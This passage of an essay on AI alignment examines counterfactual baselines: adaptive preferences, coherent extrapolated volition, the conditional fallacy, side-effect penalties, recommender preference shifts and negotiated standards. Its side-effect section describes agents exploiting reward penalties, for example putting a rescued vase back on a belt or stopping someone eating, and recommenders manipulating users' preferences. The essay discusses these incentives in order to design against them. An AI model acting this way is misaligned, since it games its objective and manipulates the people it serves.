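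Some of the questions had a factual answer, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Others depended on values, such as whether there should be more effort to recruit a group. Many older tests do not make clear which kind of answer is expected. For example, a model might have to complete "The woman worked as" with no indication of whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A request for a picture of a surgeon is ambiguous in the same way.

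Wang and colleagues cite an approach to such requests that Google's translation service has used. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a Turkish sentence about a doctor doesn't reveal the doctor's sex. The service offers both English versions and lets the user choose. An image generator could likewise show several surgeons, or ask which country and period the user has in mind. A lender can't do this, because it has to give each applicant one decision.

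## Can values be defined by what people would have wanted?

An AI assistant that works for one person can ask her what she wants, but past injustice may have shaped her wishes as well as her credit file. The assistant may therefore still need to consider what she would have wanted without that injustice.

### Learning to want less

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms, usually without noticing, by adjusting to what she can get. The political theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after a fable that illustrates this, in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those a person forms by deliberately training herself to want less, as a Stoic might.

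The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which researchers near Calcutta asked widowed people about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen took this as a sign that people who have long had very little learn to complain less, rather than as evidence that the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly describes Jayamma, a labourer at an Indian brick kiln, who did heavy work for less pay than the men and accepted this as the way things were.

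A system trained on what people choose or approve of may learn such adjustments. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the system to give answers that this model scores highly. Suppose a woman who earns less than a colleague for the same work asks what to do. One answer advises her to ask for a raise and the other advises patience. If 65 of 100 raters prefer patience because they rarely see women ask for raises, the system will learn to recommend it. Women who follow the advice will ask less often, so next year's raters will have seen even fewer examples.

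However, the raters may have good reasons. If employers in their town dismiss women who complain, patience could be sound advice. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes a similar split among theorists. Some see accepting abuse as a sign of irrationality or lost autonomy, while others think it can be a sensible response to the alternatives.

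The philosopher Serene Khader warns against dismissing what deprived people say. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants public institutions to help people whose preferences work against their own flourishing. But she wants them to deliberate with these people and build on their deeply held desires, without denying their agency. This is difficult with a training set, which records only that a rater chose the answer advising patience. If she chose it because she believes that women deserve less, correcting her answer would help. But she may have chosen it because she knows her employer would punish a complaint, in which case the correction could get someone fired.

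In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) concludes that preferences are evidence about what a system should do, but not the final standard. He also points out that calling a preference or a model biased presupposes a baseline. Many proposals derive this baseline from what people would want under better conditions.

### Knowing more, or having a different past

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't really helped him. Fred's extrapolated volition, what he would want if he were better informed and otherwise improved, is box B.

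Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should start from humanity's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". The AI would work out these wishes and act where they agree. He presents this as a starting procedure, which could then be replaced with something else if that is what people would wish under these conditions.

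By growing up together, Yudkowsky means further growth from the person you are now, not a different childhood, such as one without segregation. He doesn't want a model of the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell, so the extrapolation has to include how people influence one another. When asked how it would work, he describes an idealised version in which someone adds knowledge to your existing mind, lets you think for a year and sees what you believe after fifty more years of growing up.

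Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* starts with the humans who currently exist. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists three ways to extrapolate an individual mind, none of which changes the person's past: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having better self-knowledge with some added self-control.

The failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which may have affected financial behaviour for generations, shows the difference. Suppose a woman keeps her savings in a drawer because her family has never trusted banks. An assistant could tell her that the government now insures deposits, and she might open an account. If the Freedman's Savings Bank had survived, her family might never have learned to distrust banks, and she would have had an account since childhood.

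As a middle option, the assistant could tell her where the distrust came from. She might decide it no longer makes sense, or that her great-grandmother was right. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this because it counts only the desires a person would want it to count. In one of his examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, the thought of killing Steve would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

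If the woman learns about her history, she can therefore reject some of its effects by her own standards. Replacing her history gives her different standards without asking her, which is much harder to describe as respecting her values.

But her standards may also have adapted. Arbital's account of extrapolated volition says that if a pill made you think murder was right, murder would still be wrong, because the meaning of "right" is tied to your mind as it actually is, not as it would be after the pill. This protects against pills you might take in the future. But if growing up under segregation worked a little like such a pill, the extrapolation starts from a mind that segregation has already changed.

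Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolating far enough would correct such errors. He recalls how recently Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he wants the process to reveal which of our ordinary practices will horrify us later. It could, but that depends on the people and rules it starts with. He starts with everyone now alive, so if a past massacre reduced a people from ten million to one million, only the wishes of that one million are included at the start.

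The result also depends on how people's wishes are combined. In the essay's original rules, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. This could work against people who have learned to want less, because their wishes for something better may be weak or confused. Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the required starting procedure while he was still writing the essay, partly to avoid locking in a compromise. The procedure still needs some way to combine wishes, and he accepts that the programmers choose the starting point.

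He also accepts that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the system, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values. He suggests that someone might instead inspect the expected outcome and have the power to switch the system off. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that an underlying problem affects any AI built to do what a group wants.

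### When the supposition removes the need

Theories that define a person's values by what she would want with better knowledge or a different history can commit the conditional fallacy, which the philosopher Robert Shope described and named in 1978. A theory commits this fallacy when it defines something by what would be true in other circumstances, and the change of circumstances affects the thing being defined.

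Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, gives the example of a woman attacked in a dark street who is too frightened to choose to do anything. According to one theory, she is able to scream if she would succeed in screaming whenever she chose to. She meets this condition because it concerns a situation in which she is free of the terror that actually prevents her from screaming.

Suppose Ruth is 73 and can't read. When she was six, her county closed its public schools rather than integrate them. Her AI assistant can spend $500 for her, and she asks for a sewing machine because, she says, reading is for other people. The assistant could also buy her a reading course or a newspaper subscription.

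| Whose wish the assistant follows | Likely choice |
|---|---|
| Ruth as she is | Sewing machine |
| Ruth if she knew every relevant fact, choosing for herself | Sewing machine, since she already knows what the newspaper would report |
| Ruth if she had gone to school, choosing for herself | Newspaper |
| Either improved Ruth, choosing for the actual Ruth | Probably the reading course |

The actual Ruth may need the reading course more than anything else on the list. If she had been educated, she wouldn't want it for herself because she could already read. If the assistant bought what Ruth would have wanted without the injustice, it would buy her a newspaper, which the actual Ruth can't read.

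The last row of the table follows a well-known reply. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Peter Railton's proposal to give a person full information and flawless practical reasoning, then ask what he would want his actual self to want. Michael Smith calls this kind of view an advice model and contrasts it with an example model, in which the actual person copies the ideal one. Southwood illustrates the difference with Alma, a squash player who has just lost a match and would punch her opponent if she tried to shake hands. An ideally rational Alma would shake hands, but she would advise the actual Alma to go and cool off.

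Advice deals with this difficulty well, but it also makes the corrected history matter less. To advise Ruth, the educated Ruth must know that the actual Ruth can't read, how good her eyesight is and how she spends her days. Much of her usefulness then comes from information that an adviser with Ruth's own past could also have. The different past mainly removes the belief that reading is for other people. It may also give her tastes that the actual Ruth doesn't share, such as a love of long novels, and it isn't obvious why those should count.

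An adviser can also adapt too much to how things are, which Southwood calls the concessional fallacy. If employers dismiss women who ask for equal pay, a wise adviser might tell one woman to be patient. But a developer who turned that advice into a rule about what women should accept would be treating the employers' behaviour as unable to change. Discussing how much rich people should give to the poor, Southwood argues that we should distinguish what people won't do now from what they wouldn't do even after agreeing to a rule that required it. Perhaps the employers pay unfairly now but would stop if everyone agreed to a rule against it. The assistant could then help the woman keep her job without assuming that unequal pay is unavoidable.

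### Comparing an agent with doing nothing

Researchers who design AI agents, systems that act to achieve a goal, also rely on counterfactual baselines. They usually want to prevent damage that nobody thought to prohibit, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

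Reward for the task − β × (difference between the actual state and the baseline state)

β determines how much side effects matter. The baseline could be how things stood at the start, but then the agent would have a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and the agent has an incentive to prevent this because a meal is irreversible.

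The inaction baseline instead describes what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, which causes a different problem. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing from that moment onwards, which leaves the vase safe once the agent has rescued it.

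Suppose an agent runs a town's water network. Years ago, officials closed the valve to a neighbourhood of 400 homes because of who lived there. If the agent does nothing, the valve stays closed. If every home whose supply differs from this baseline adds to the agent's penalty, reopening the valve is penalised as heavily as cutting off 400 other homes. Krakovna and colleagues' preferred measure penalises only the loss of possible future states. It therefore penalises neither opening a valve that the agent can close again nor leaving the homes without water.

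Updating the baseline at every step also builds in any damage already done. If the agent wrongly cuts off a street's water on Monday, it is penalized that day. By Tuesday, the street would be dry even if the agent did nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to repair its mistake.

These penalties can still be sensible, because their designers want to restrain an agent whose goal may be badly specified. A baseline without past injustice could be dangerous. An agent penalized for every difference between the actual town and one where officials never discriminated would have a reason to change who lives where and who owns what, even if nobody had asked. It seems safer to keep the cautious baseline and make reconnecting the homes part of the task, although the designers then have to notice that the homes need reconnecting.

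### Natural preferences and protected opinions

Side effects can include changes in what people want. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles users see, can become more successful by making users easier to please. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They penalise shifts outside a range the designers consider safe. One option is to count as safe the shifts that would happen without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders that stayed within the safe range avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

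"Natural" here means only that the recommender did not cause the shift. Suppose a girl's interest in engineering is 30 out of 100, and discouragement from teachers and classmates would lower it to 15. A recommender that regularly shows her women engineers might keep it at 30. Measured against the natural course, this recommender has shifted her preferences by 15 points, while one that lets her interest fall has not shifted them at all. A designer can define a different range as safe, but must then say which influences on a child are acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in people's values from illegitimate ones.

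Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt take a different approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They apply path-specific effects, which Nabi and Shpitser used to define discrimination, to an agent's own goal. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", such as users' political opinions, and the agent gets no credit for results that it achieves by changing that part. If a is the agent's action, Z(a) the opinions that result and R the reward, an ordinary agent maximises the average of R(a, Z(a)). The path-specific agent maximises the average of

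R(a, Z(a₀))

where a₀ is a baseline action and Z(a₀) the opinions people would then have.

For example, a news service can show furious articles or balanced ones. Furious articles get 50 clicks from readers as they are and another 20 because they make readers angrier. Balanced articles get 55 clicks and don't change readers' opinions. An ordinary agent shows the furious articles because they get 70 clicks in total. The path-specific agent ignores the extra 20, so it compares 50 with 55 and shows the balanced articles. It may still change people's opinions by accident, since the method removes only the incentive to do so.

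The designer again chooses the baseline, which may contain opinions that an earlier injustice produced. If the girl's interest in engineering is the delicate part and would fall to 15 under a₀, the agent plans as if it will be 15 whatever the agent does. The agent then has no reason to discourage her further, but also no reason to encourage her. We may want that from a company that sells advertising, but it would be a strange design for a careers adviser, whose job is partly to show people options they hadn't considered.

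### Acting where the versions agree

Counterfactual wishes can still be useful when the possible counterfactuals lead to the same choice. In the toy redlining model, a lender with a cutoff of 660 could approve the Black borrower without choosing between her two counterfactual scores, because both meet the cutoff. Similarly, we don't need to know exactly what Fred would be like with more knowledge to know that he would choose the box with the diamond.

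The improved versions of Ruth disagree about sewing machines and newspapers, but each would probably want someone to tell the actual Ruth, once and politely, that the library offers free reading classes. Ruth may not object, since she can say no. Spending her $500 on a course against her wishes has much less support. So the assistant can mention the classes and buy the sewing machine without deciding which improved Ruth has the most authority.

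Yudkowsky builds a similar caution into his proposal. He calls the unpredictability of someone's extrapolated wishes "spread", and says that where it is large, the system should leave people's options open. He would require more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent a particular disaster. If the results are too chaotic, an early system should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. He doesn't think the system has to predict every detail, since it might be enough to know with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something.

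He is stricter about ordinary helpers. He says a person who wants to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept after an explanation, because people are bad at predicting one another's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's "own good". He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but his rule for friends seems right for Ruth's assistant.

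Someone could produce agreement by leaving out the versions that disagree. All the versions could also share a mistake, for example if none of them knows that the library classes are too far away for Ruth to attend.

Waiting for agreement also favours the status quo. If half the acceptable versions would reopen the valve and half would not, a system that acts only when they agree leaves 400 homes without water. If it refers such cases to people, as the lender could, the repair is delayed, but people can still see that it is needed.

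### Asking actual people

Designers could ask the people affected to agree on rules instead of estimating what they would have wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this as an alternative to satisfying preferences. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that its stakeholders have negotiated.

They sketch such standards for an assistant, which should not pretend to be certain about what its user values. When her options are hard to compare, it should help her make an informed choice without deciding for her which is best, and it should let her values develop without manipulating them. These standards would allow Ruth's assistant to mention the classes without first working out who Ruth would have been.

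Negotiated standards can also give some people more say than others. If most raters don't notice insults to a minority, averaging everyone's judgments would produce a system that insults the minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking the people most affected, who may know most about the harm, or sometimes giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This fits Khader's advice better than having a model predict what deprived people would say if they weren't deprived.

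But negotiation doesn't remove the need for a baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that, on some theories, an agreement is fair if everyone gains compared with an "originally fair bargaining position". Suppose a company and the residents of a poor district can share $100 million from a new AI service if they reach a deal. Without a deal, the company would have $50 million and the residents $10 million. If they split the extra $40 million equally, the company gets $70 million and the residents get $30 million. But if each side would have had $30 million without a deal in a world without past injustice, the same rule applied from that baseline gives each of them $50 million.

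Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding test, which is that nobody could reasonably reject the standards. This test doesn't require correcting the distribution of money first, since the residents could argue that the company's stronger position is itself unfair. But it relies on the residents being willing to object, and someone who has learned to expect little may accept $30 million gratefully.

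When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes let an AI system follow standards that people would hypothetically accept. This brings back the conditional fallacy. Southwood points out that perfectly rational people might agree to settle every dispute through long discussions that include everyone, but actual people often lack the time, and when they try, the loudest person may win. He would therefore ask what rules ideal people would adopt for circumstances like ours. That is reasonable, but the AI system would again be following standards chosen by hypothetical people.

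Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to relying on negotiation even among actual people, because a fair procedure may endorse bad values if the parties hold them. They would require every system to be competent and to respect factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, whatever people prefer. Local values could then guide the choices these requirements leave open.

Such a floor would rule out a system that flatters Ruth or lies to her about the classes. But it wouldn't do much about her low expectations, because Kazeev and Phan judge competence by how well a system achieves the user's goal, and Ruth's goal is a sewing machine. Their requirement about law concerns whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, and they say it does not imply every statute is just.

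They also discuss a simpler use of counterfactuals, which is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They call this an improvement on ordinary feedback but worry that people's existing beliefs will influence their answers. The assistant might ask Ruth, "If you could learn to read in six months, would you want to?" Her answer could be wrong, but it would be her own, and the assistant can ask again after she has visited a class.

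The strongest practical argument for involving actual people is probably that they can be asked again. An agreement can include a date for reopening it, and people who asked for little when they had few options may ask for more once they have better ones. Großmann (2026) is less optimistic, arguing in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that choosing a fair process only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining what makes the process fair. He also warns that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. If women have spent five years using an assistant that recommends patience, their approval at the next negotiation is weak evidence that its advice was good. The negotiators could also ask women who never used it, and look at what happened to those who asked for a raise despite its advice.
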